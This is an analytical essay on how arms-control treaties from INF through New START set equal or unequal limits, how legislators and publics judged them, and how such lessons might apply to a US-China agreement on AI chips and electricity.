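On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To reach zero, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A ban depends less on an exact starting count than a ceiling does, because any missile found after the deadline is a violation. The treaty left other imbalances in place, including the Pact's advantage in tanks, which NATO had long relied on nuclear weapons to offset. Geiger writes in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that West Germany was less enthusiastic about the prospect of the treaty than one might expect.

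The Soviet Union also changed its policy on military data. In July 1988 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his Pact colleagues that they must publish accurate figures because Western intelligence already knew them to within about 10,000 troops and 1,000 tanks. "We can no longer hide anything," he said, according to the Warsaw Pact's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988).

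Yazov still believed in offsetting advantages. He said the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO, but that NATO's lead in helicopters and anti-tank weapons balanced the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery. He complained that NATO wanted the Pact to give up its advantages on land while refusing to negotiate over attack aircraft, helicopters and navies. That November, a British government statement in Hansard (1988) confirmed that NATO did want to eliminate the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery.

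The two alliances then published rival counts of their forces in Europe, and Air & Space Forces Magazine set the counts side by side. The table's last column gives the ceilings in the treaty the alliances signed in 1990.

| | NATO's count: Pact / NATO | Pact's count: Pact / NATO | Treaty ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 / 16,424 | 59,470 / 30,690 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 43,400 / 14,458 | 71,560 / 57,060 | 20,000 |
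| Combat aircraft | 8,250 / 3,977 | 7,876 / 7,130 | 6,800 |

Much of the disagreement came from definitions, such as whether to include equipment in storage. American officials also objected that the Pact had counted naval forces and American units assigned to missions outside Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. The newspaper's *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reported that Western counts differed too: NATO said the Pact had far more troops, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London gave NATO a small lead. Both alliances agreed that the Pact had many more tanks, which gave negotiators a firmer starting point than they had had for troops.

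### Equal ceilings in 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in Paris on November 19, 1990, limited weapons from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. In addition to the ceilings in the table, it limited each alliance to 30,000 armored combat vehicles and 2,000 attack helicopters.

By NATO's earlier count, the Pact would have to remove 31,500 tanks, while NATO could add more than 3,500. By the Pact's count, the Pact would have to remove 39,470 and NATO 10,690. The treaty used its own definitions instead, and before signing it the Soviet Union moved thousands of tanks and guns east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. The Pact therefore did not have to destroy as many weapons as these figures suggest, but it still gave up far more of its strength in Europe than NATO did.

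Negotiators also settled how to handle the data. Governments would formally exchange updated figures, using agreed definitions, when they signed, and inspectors would then check them, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1990). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, each country had to accept inspections equal in number to 20 percent of its declared military units and sites during the treaty's first 120 days, and to 10 percent in each of the next three years. The arrangement resembled the 1983 idea of signing first and checking the numbers before making cuts, which American officials had expected the East to reject.

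The treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances but not for their largest members. A "sufficiency rule" limited the share of weapons in the treaty area that any one country could hold. NATO proposed 30 percent, which would have allowed the Soviet Union 12,000 of the 40,000 permitted tanks. The final Soviet limit was 13,300. When the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, the Soviet Union's tank allowance was two-thirds of NATO's, and it no longer had allies to supply the rest.

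### The form of the terms and the change of policy

Equal ceilings alone cannot explain the CFE Treaty, because the Pact had accepted an equal ceiling on troops in 1978 and the talks still failed. By 1990 Moscow was also willing to publish figures, admit inspectors and give up a large lead, and it had begun to do so before the treaty existed. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe, and about half of the tanks left during 1989. NATO had earlier offered the Option III package in exchange for the withdrawal of 1,700 tanks.

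As communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989, the Soviet Union also lost much of its ability to keep troops there or count on its allies' armies. A lead in tanks was therefore worth less to Moscow than in 1975, whatever the terms of a treaty.

The terms probably still helped. Inspectors can count tanks more easily than soldiers, and the ceilings on aircraft and helicopters answered part of Yazov's complaint, although navies remained outside the treaty. The equal figures also let Moscow present large unilateral concessions as a shared standard. Gorbachev might also have accepted a trade of tanks for aircraft or ships, but NATO wanted to remove the Pact's lead in tanks and would not negotiate over navies, so the two alliances never tried such a trade.

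## START I and New START: equal totals with unequal counting rules

On July 31, 1991, eight months after the CFE Treaty, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in Moscow. It set the same ceilings for both countries, on warheads and throw-weight as well as missiles and bombers, but counted their bombers differently. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, though each could carry up to twice that many.

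### START I's common ceilings

The two countries had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reach the final limits, which the US State Department's *START Treaty* lists. The US government's commentary, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives each side's forces in September 1990, counted under the treaty's rules.

| | Ceiling for each side | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
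|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Heavy missiles | 154 | None | 308 |
| Missile throw-weight, metric tons | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The limits in the last two rows addressed the main complaint against SALT II. In 1974 Kissinger doubted that Moscow would rebuild its force to fit a throw-weight limit of 6 million pounds. In 1991 Moscow accepted a limit of about 7.9 million pounds, which required it to cut its throw-weight by 46 percent. The United States could have increased its own by half under the same limit.

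START I set an equal ceiling on heavy missiles, but it limited only the Soviet Union, because the United States had none and the treaty banned new types. In a separate letter, the Soviet Union promised to eliminate at least 22 heavy launchers a year, enough to halve the force in seven years.

START I also set a rule for converting throw-weight into warheads, which Jackson had never done. Each existing type of missile had an agreed number of warheads. Most new types would count as the largest number of warheads they had carried in a test flight, subject to a minimum. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and 100-kilogram reentry vehicles would count as at least four warheads. According to the commentary, modern missiles use about half their throw-weight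 for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient.

The totals excluded some weapons that the two sides had long argued over. American negotiators again refused to count forward-based systems. The two governments used political declarations, separate from the treaty, to deal with the Backfire bomber and with nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines.

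### How START I counted bombers

Under START I, one counted warhead did not always equal one physical weapon. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

Under START I, the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, although they were allowed to carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry up to 16. Each additional bomber was assigned as many warheads as the largest number of cruise missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. An extra B-52H would count as 20 warheads, even if it was equipped for only 12.

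Suppose each country had 100 bombers with cruise missiles and 100 with only bombs and short-range missiles, and that each bomber in the second group could carry 16 weapons.

| Invented fleet | American rule: counted / carried | Soviet rule: counted / carried |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers with cruise missiles | 1,000 / 2,000 | 800 / 1,600 |
| 100 bombers with other weapons | 100 / 1,600 | 100 / 1,600 |
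| Total | 1,100 / 3,600 | 900 / 3,200 |

If the United States also had 4,900 warheads on missiles, it would be exactly at the limit of 6,000. Its forces could carry 8,500.

The discount favored the United States, which relied more on bombers. Subtracting missile warheads from the 1990 totals leaves 2,353 counted warheads on American bombers and 855 on Soviet ones. Soviet negotiators complained that the basic rule undercounted cruise missiles, and the stricter count above 150 bombers was a compromise to meet that concern. The Soviet Union also received a discount, which allowed it 1,440 uncounted cruise missiles on 180 bombers, compared with 1,500 on 150 bombers for the United States.

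The Soviet Union, however, had too few bombers with cruise missiles to use the full discount. Its 855 counted warheads, at eight per bomber, imply at most 106 such bombers, so it would have had to build or convert more than 70 others.

### New START and one warhead per bomber

START I expired in December 2009. By then the United States and Russia also had the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but let each decide which warheads to count. The United States included bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons.

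New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev signed in Prague on April 8, 2010, again set common rules for both countries. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a combined total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It had no separate limits on heavy missiles or throw-weight, and each side could choose its own mix of forces.

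New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. Each side declared its totals, and inspectors could check a missile chosen at random. Each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, a number the negotiators chose arbitrarily. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none to count.

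The service's estimates of the two forces in 2010 show how much difference this made.

| Estimates for 2010 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | 1,652 | 1,931 |
| Bombers | 94 | 77 |
| Weapons for those bombers | 500 | 856 |
| Total with all bomber weapons | 2,152 | 2,787 |
| Total counting each bomber as one | 1,746 | 2,008 |

If every bomber weapon had counted, the United States would have needed to remove 602 warheads to reach the ceiling of 1,550, and Russia 1,237. Under the bomber rule, they needed to remove only 196 and 458. By these estimates, the rule reduced the combined number of warheads they had to remove by nearly two-thirds.

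It also favored Russia, leaving out an estimated 779 Russian weapons and 406 American ones. But the American estimate allows only about four weapons for each B-52, which could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Fully loaded, the 76 B-52s alone could carry 1,520, while Russia's 77 bombers could carry 1,232 at 16 each. Measured by carrying capacity, the rule favored the United States, so both governments had a reason to accept it.

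Critics noticed the effect at once. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* pointed out that a country already near the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only about 150 weapons, or less than 9 percent, although supporters had described the treaty as a cut of about a third. It added that the bomber rule might make even that reduction unnecessary. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, advertised a warhead limit 74 percent below START I's, which is arithmetically correct but compares treaties that counted warheads differently.

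Both countries met the limits by the deadline of February 5, 2018. The United States then had 1,350 counted warheads on 652 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,444 on 527. Washington now led in launchers and Moscow in warheads, the reverse of 1972, though the gaps were much smaller.

### The Senate's condition on tactical weapons

New START did not limit tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are generally smaller. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4847* (2010), Senator George LeMieux, a Florida Republican, compared it to a gun treaty that covered rifles and shotguns but left out pistols. He said Russia had 3,000 tactical weapons and the United States had 300. Adding about 1,500 strategic warheads for each side gave Russia 4,500 weapons and the United States 1,800.

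Nobody in the debate had a firm figure for Russia. Susan Collins of Maine cited an official commission's estimate of 3,800. Another speaker used an estimate of 5,390, according to the Congressional Record (2010) for December 19.

LeMieux wanted to amend the treaty to require that talks on the disparity begin within a year. John Kerry, who managed the treaty on the Senate floor, agreed that such talks were necessary but argued that Russia would join them only if New START passed first. The amendment lost by 62 votes to 35 on December 20, according to the Congressional Record (2010).

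Two days later the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Its resolution, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), included a version of LeMieux's demand. Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify that the United States would seek to open negotiations with Russia within a year "to address the disparity" in tactical weapons. The president also had to report to the Senate every year until the two countries reached an agreement. Unlike the amendment, these requirements bound only the American government, so Russia did not have to approve them.

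All 26 senators who voted against the treaty had supported LeMieux's amendment. So had seven who voted for the treaty, including Collins. With 97 senators voting, approval required 65 votes, so the treaty would have failed by one vote if those seven had opposed it. Its approval therefore depended on senators who were unhappy about the disparity. The roll calls do not show that the condition persuaded the seven, since the resolution also contained promises on missile defense and on modernizing nuclear weapons.

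The Senate's 2010 condition was binding, whereas the Jackson Amendment only advised the president. But Jackson had asked for American levels no lower than Soviet ones, while the 2010 condition required only an attempt to negotiate, not equal numbers.

The two also covered different weapons. In 1972 Jackson kept American nuclear forces in Europe out of the count. By 2010 Russia had the advantage in shorter-range weapons, and American senators wanted to discuss them. The Federation of American Scientists had complained about this pattern in 1975.

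A less noticed declaration in the same resolution was closer to Jackson's wording. It called for the president to manage the cuts so that Russia's counted forces never exceeded American ones by enough to create a dangerous "strategic imbalance". This would have allowed a small Russian lead, which Jackson's text did not. Michael Krepon had predicted such a contest in 2009, writing in Arms Control Wonk that Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona came closest to Jackson's methods. Kyl was trying to define an acceptable treaty while the Obama administration was still negotiating one, and he later voted against New START.

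### The expiry of New START

The two governments extended New START in 2021 for five years, the only extension it permitted, and it expired on February 5, 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

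Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, defended the decision in Geneva the next day. In the speech, published as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said that New START had covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. He recalled that the Senate had insisted on a further agreement about tactical weapons, and said that successive administrations had tried and failed to get one. He also complained that the treaty did not cover new Russian weapons, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile, or any Chinese ones. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026), which supports the decision, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as adding that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023.

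We can judge from these events whether counting rules reconcile equal totals with unlike forces or hide differences that cause trouble later. The bomber rules held up well. They were published in the treaties, and START I and New START together limited the two forces for most of three decades. DiNanno did not mention bombers, and he said New START's inspections and data exchanges had contributed to verification and to a balance in deployed strategic forces.

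The treatment of tactical weapons did cause trouble. The treaty left out about 3,000 Russian weapons and 300 American ones, which had the same effect as counting them as zero. The bomber discounts had given neither side much to complain about because they were roughly matched, at least on paper, with 1,500 uncounted missiles on one side and 1,440 on the other. Leaving out tactical weapons gave the United States a grievance, which the Senate recorded in 2010 and the administration used 15 years later as a reason to let the limits end.

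Still, as Kerry warned, insisting on including tactical weapons in 2010 might have produced no treaty. The grievance was also only one of several reasons New START expired, and American officials put at least as much weight on China.

### Equal ceilings for three powers

Rubio said that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. DiNanno expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. These figures cover the whole stockpile, whereas New START counted only deployed strategic warheads, so any three-way treaty would first need a common rule for which warheads to count.

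The level of a common ceiling would also be hard to set. As a rough illustration, suppose all 600 Chinese warheads counted. A ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its force while the United States and Russia cut nothing, much as the Vladivostok ceilings had allowed the United States to build up. A ceiling of 600 would require the United States and Russia to go about 61 percent below their New START limit.

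Three equal forces would also leave each country facing twice its own number if the other two acted together. Rubio's warning that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers" reflects this concern. In 1974, Brezhnev made a similar argument about British and French missiles.

No set of numbers can solve the problem for all three. If the United States must equal Russia and China combined, and Russia must equal the United States and China combined, then China must have zero. If China makes the same demand, all three must have zero. A treaty could give one country enough to match the other two combined, but those two would have to accept lower levels, which Jackson had told American presidents never to do.

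China has refused to negotiate on any of these terms. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being. He also said it would not enter an arms race with any country, according to SpaceWar. China's arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so a freeze would formalize its inferior position, while an equal ceiling near their levels would legitimize the buildup that Washington wants to stop.

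The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, nevertheless proposes that all three countries, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Like the Interim Agreement of 1972, a freeze would start from existing forces and so postpone the question of equal numbers. It would be easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent settlement, and China would have the strongest reason to ask how long it would last.

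Contacts since the expiry have produced little. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that Washington and Moscow would do nothing drastic for six months. American and Russian officials met in Geneva later that February, and the Americans planned to meet a Chinese delegation the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

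On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. In December the Arms Control Association reported that neither Russia nor China was negotiating with the United States.

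## How legislators and publics judge unequal terms

In November 1974 Ford told Brezhnev that American politics made an unequal agreement impossible. Twenty-six months earlier, the Senate had approved one, the Interim Agreement, by 88 votes to 2. Anyone who claims that domestic audiences insist on equal figures has to explain both events, as well as polls from the period suggesting that most voters knew too little about the talks to compare the figures.

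### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a national leader to someone playing at two tables at once. At the first, negotiators from two governments reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each government's constituents, who may be legislators, generals, interest groups or voters, decide whether to accept it. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

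A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing worse. Ford used this argument at Vladivostok, and Brezhnev gave up his lead of 200 launchers. If the Senate had also insisted on equal throw-weight, the two sides' win-sets might not have overlapped.

The Senate's two-thirds rule narrows the range of treaties the United States can ratify. Suppose 60 senators would accept either a treaty with equal numbers of launchers or one that gave the rival 200 more, and another 15 would accept only equal numbers. Both treaties would have majority support, but only the equal one, with 75 votes, would reach two-thirds. An observer might conclude that the Senate demands equality, although 60 senators would accept less.

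Constituents also compare an agreement with no agreement, rather than with a better one. Kissinger relied on this comparison to defend the Interim Agreement. Senators who believed his forecast of how Soviet forces would grow without a freeze had more reason to accept unequal numbers than those who doubted it.

Putnam cited the SALT talks as an issue on which constituents mostly want the same thing. Nobody at home complains that a treaty cuts the rival's forces too deeply, but they disagree about how much to risk for better terms. A trade between different kinds of forces, such as naval and air, is harder to manage because the losses fall on different groups. An equal overall limit avoids some of this conflict by letting each country choose its own mix of forces later.

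Internal divisions can make a deal easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of constituents would accept only agreement A, 45 percent would accept only agreement B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each agreement can win 55 percent, so the negotiator has two chances of finding one that the other country will sign. Both would fail under the Senate's two-thirds rule, which makes it particularly hard to approve trades that please one faction at another's expense.

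Nixon avoided that requirement by making the Interim Agreement an executive agreement, but he still needed Congress's approval because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 barred the government from agreeing to limit American forces or armaments except by treaty or with further legislation. Legislation required a simple majority in each house instead of two-thirds of the Senate. An agreement on AI chips might fall outside the act, which refers to armed forces and armaments, but Congress could still refuse to pass any laws needed to carry it out.

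### The price of an endorsement

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, offer an explanation of Senate votes that does not depend on equal figures. They built a mathematical model of ratification and compared it with the history of four agreements. In the model, each politician values a given level of military effort as follows:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the country spends on its military, and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's portion of what the two rivals are contesting, multiplied by g, which is higher for hawks (politicians who care more about military strength) than for doves.

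If each country spends 25 percent of its resources, each gets half of the contested good. If one drops to 24 percent, it gets about 49 percent of the good and has slightly more left for civilian use. The value of a deal therefore changes gradually, even at the point where the numbers stop being equal. The equation would need an extra term to capture Schlesinger's concern about how unequal totals would look.

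In the model, a treaty's prospects depend on trust. The president knows whether the rival is likely to keep the agreement, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. If the president is a dove who would like to cut forces anyway, the senator learns little from the president's signature about whether the treaty is safe. The senator looks instead to a better-informed colleague, preferably a hawk.

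A hawkish senator can demand something in return for endorsing a treaty, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains informative even if everyone knows about the bargain, because a hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty. Other senators can judge the treaty partly by how much the president had to concede. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium and expect them to be larger for dovish presidents.

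Nixon conceded little to win support for the 1972 agreement. He promised the Joint Chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber, programs that Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway". In *The United States and SALT (1979)*, a broadcast transcript, the 1972 chairman of the Joint Chiefs says the imbalance in the agreement deeply concerned him. He supported the agreement because Nixon had made a firm commitment to modernize American forces. Jackson accepted the administration's support for his amendment, which came with a promise of equality in the next agreement.

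Carter had to offer more to win Senate support for a treaty with equal totals. After failing to persuade Jackson and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, the White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defense specialist. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida explained that one colleague could matter so much because most senators had no time to master SALT, "so you look around for somebody you can trust".

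Nunn had concerns about the treaty, including verification, but he mainly demanded a larger defense budget. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for annual increases of at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. On December 12 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. Nunn was still not satisfied, and the invasion of Afghanistan two weeks later ended the bargaining.

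The wider voting record also gives little sign that equal terms produce larger majorities.

| Agreement | Main limits | President who signed | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Soviet lead in missile launchers | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
| SALT II | Equal totals | Carter, Democrat | None |
| INF Treaty | Zero for both | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
| START I | Equal ceilings | George H. W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 |
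| Moscow Treaty | Same range for both | George W. Bush, Republican | Unanimous |
| New START | Equal ceilings | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

The Interim Agreement, the only one with openly unequal limits, passed almost unanimously, while the two agreements signed by Democrats had the most trouble winning approval. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of party from everything else that changed between 1972 and 2010. The Interim Agreement was temporary, so its success is poor evidence that the Senate would have accepted the same numbers permanently.

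Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, blames Carter's handling of SALT II for much of the difficulty in winning ratification. Administration officials often presented the treaty as a modest step toward a better one. Platt argues that this drew attention to its defects and discouraged senators who might have supported a more ambitious case for it. On this view, Carter might have won ratification without changing the terms, although events abroad would still have made it difficult.

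### What the public knew and wanted

In June 1971, 19 months after the SALT talks began, only 29 percent of Americans in a White House poll said they had heard of them. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989) reports the figure in a review of more than 500 surveys on nuclear weapons and arms control. Public knowledge of the talks remained limited for the rest of the decade. A January 1979 poll cited by Platt found that a substantial majority did not know which countries were taking part. In December 2010, shortly before the vote on New START, 83 percent told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it.

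People who knew almost nothing about the terms of a SALT agreement still supported the general idea. In March 1977, 77 percent favored a new agreement to limit warheads and missiles. But support for the actual treaty collapsed during 1979, according to the NBC News and Associated Press polls that Platt reports.

| "This new SALT agreement", 1979 | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% |
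| July | 50% | 40% |
| September | 43% | 50% |

The treaty's equal totals did not change during those months, so they cannot explain the decline, but they did not prevent it either. Graham adds that support for arms control negotiations in general held at about 70 percent throughout the SALT II period. He criticizes Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, for treating this as support for the treaty.

American opinion was also shifting from equality toward superiority. In July 1978, more people wanted the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted it to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 percent thought the United States needed to be stronger and 43 percent preferred equal strength. By January 1981, the figures were 52 and 39 percent. An equal treaty would have formalized a balance that the larger group considered inadequate.

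Earlier polls on missile defense suggest that people cared about matching a rival but did not necessarily want to stop at parity. In June 1968 interviewers asked Americans to rate several proposals from minus 3 to plus 3. Thirty-nine percent gave the highest rating to a limited American defense system costing about $5 billion. When asked to suppose that the Soviets had an active program, 66 percent gave the highest rating to having an American one. The second question mentioned no cost, which may explain some of the difference. In April 1969, 78 percent agreed that it was better to be overprepared militarily than "caught short without proper defenses". Graham reproduces both surveys.

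In a later poll, 77 percent said they would reject an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep its advantage in conventional weapons in Europe, according to *Public Opinion About Arms Control*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly. Even more, 83 percent, would reject an agreement that the United States could not verify. The question about conventional weapons told people about the Soviet advantage, which many might not otherwise have considered, and the column used the results to argue against the negotiations of the time.

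None of these polls tested the question directly by showing randomly chosen groups the same treaty with either equal or unequal limits. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) used a randomized experiment on a large national sample of American adults to study how ideas of fairness affect approval of a leader, but it concerned settlements that could avert a war, not limits on weapons. Trager argues that leaders have less incentive to accept a settlement that appears forced on them, and that a rival's aggressive public statements make compromise harder. If the same holds for arms control, a government might find it easier to defend a modest disadvantage that it helped negotiate than equal terms that its rival announced as a victory.

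### Whether voters follow trusted leaders

If voters know little and senators rely on specialists, who endorses an agreement might matter more than the numbers in it. Survey experiments on reconciliation with rival states support part of this idea, finding that voters trust a peace initiative more readily from a hawkish leader than from a dovish one.

Graham is skeptical that voters generally adopt the views of elites. During the 1969 debate over missile defense, Americans with postgraduate education turned against building a system, but the wider public continued to support one despite heavy press coverage of the argument. Graham did find that Nixon's strongest supporters, who at first opposed a SALT agreement, later accepted it. He estimates that a conservative president can win over about 10 percent of the population in this way, and argues that SALT I was popular enough to pass without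 them.

The evidence that trusted endorsers matter is stronger for the Senate. Chiles described the process openly, and White House aides repeatedly predicted that other senators would follow Nunn. The figures still matter, because endorsers have their own standards. Jackson wanted equal levels in the next treaty, and Nunn wanted more defense spending. In 2010 senators obtained a promise to seek talks on tactical weapons. Two of these three demands concerned an imbalance between the rivals, so equal figures, or a commitment to pursue them, can be one of an endorser's conditions.

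An endorser also helps only as long as others trust both that person and the bargain behind the endorsement. A later government may inherit an unequal number without the admiral or senator who once defended it, as happened in Japan after 1922.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

The Five-Power Treaty, signed in Washington on February 6, 1922, limited the battleships and battlecruisers of the main naval powers. The United States and Britain could eventually have 525,000 tons of these ships each, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60, which would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

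Japan received a different kind of compensation. Article XIX barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. It covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet fighting near Japan would have no strong base close by. The United States also had two oceans to defend, and it would have needed to send 60 percent of its battleships across the Pacific to match Japan's full force.

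This offsetting trade of ships for bases was militarily reasonable for Japan. Kato Tomosaburo, an admiral and the navy minister, led the Japanese delegation and accepted it. His chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji, opposed the ratio. Kato Tomosaburo had the authority to overrule him, but after Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, opponents of the ratio gained influence in the navy.

The dispute returned with the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan won close to 70 percent in some classes but not in heavy cruisers. Putnam uses the treaty to show that ratification need not be democratic, since officials then interpreted Japan's constitution as giving the military a special role in the process. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi secured approval over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year.

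In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In the talks on a replacement, its delegates had abandoned the trade of 1922 and demanded numerical equality, with a common upper limit for the three largest navies. They walked out in January 1936 when the others refused.

The ratio was only one reason Japan rejected the naval limits. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, and its military leaders wanted freedom to expand. They might also have rejected equal limits that obstructed their plans. Still, the 5:5:3 ratio gave opponents a simple grievance, while explaining the value of Article XIX required a map and some knowledge of naval logistics. The unequal terms lasted almost 15 years, whereas the US Senate accepted a Soviet lead in launchers for only five.

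### China and agreements that preserve a gap

In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would join three-way nuclear talks the next day if the United States would come down to China's level. He added that he knew this would not happen. He was asking for equal numbers at the lower side's level, the opposite of the high ceiling Ford accepted at Vladivostok.

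China has accepted a common rule that preserved a rival's lead. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after about 45 nuclear tests of its own and more than 1,000 by the United States. The treaty banned further tests by both countries, which left the United States with far more test data. China gave up less than it might appear, because it had finished its last series of tests only two months earlier and has never ratified the treaty. Its signature is still a reason to doubt that Beijing would refuse every agreement that leaves it second, including one to pace AI development. Chinese leaders may distinguish between a rule that assigns China a lower number and a common rule that happens to preserve an existing gap.

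Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf find 84 to 88 percent support among Americans, across both parties, for arms control talks with Russia and China, but limited knowledge of specific agreements. The SALT polls suggest that this should not be read as support for particular terms. A poll on an AI agreement with China would not measure support for particular terms either, unless pollsters told respondents what each country could keep. If they asked about trading chips for electricity, they would also have to explain what the trade was worth.

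## Chips, algorithms and energy as things to be traded

A government would need an exchange rate between chips and electricity to explain to voters what a trade of one for the other was worth. The idea of such a trade comes from a common view of what each country does best. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues that the American lead in AI depends only on computing power, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else, including algorithmic innovation and electricity generation. If he is right, each side has something to offer, but whether these assets can offset each other depends on how they combine to produce AI.

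### The balance in 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate is dated October 27, 2026, and draws on customs records. In early 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the shares at about 75 and 15 percent, but it measured a sample of 500 large systems, so the difference is not evidence that China's share fell.

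Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. If the rest of that total is right, the true figure could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. The smuggling estimate also excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit.

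The gap in new production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent using the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia.

China leads in electricity. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (April 2025) that China had added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. This rough comparison of national grids does not show how much power either country can deliver to data centers.

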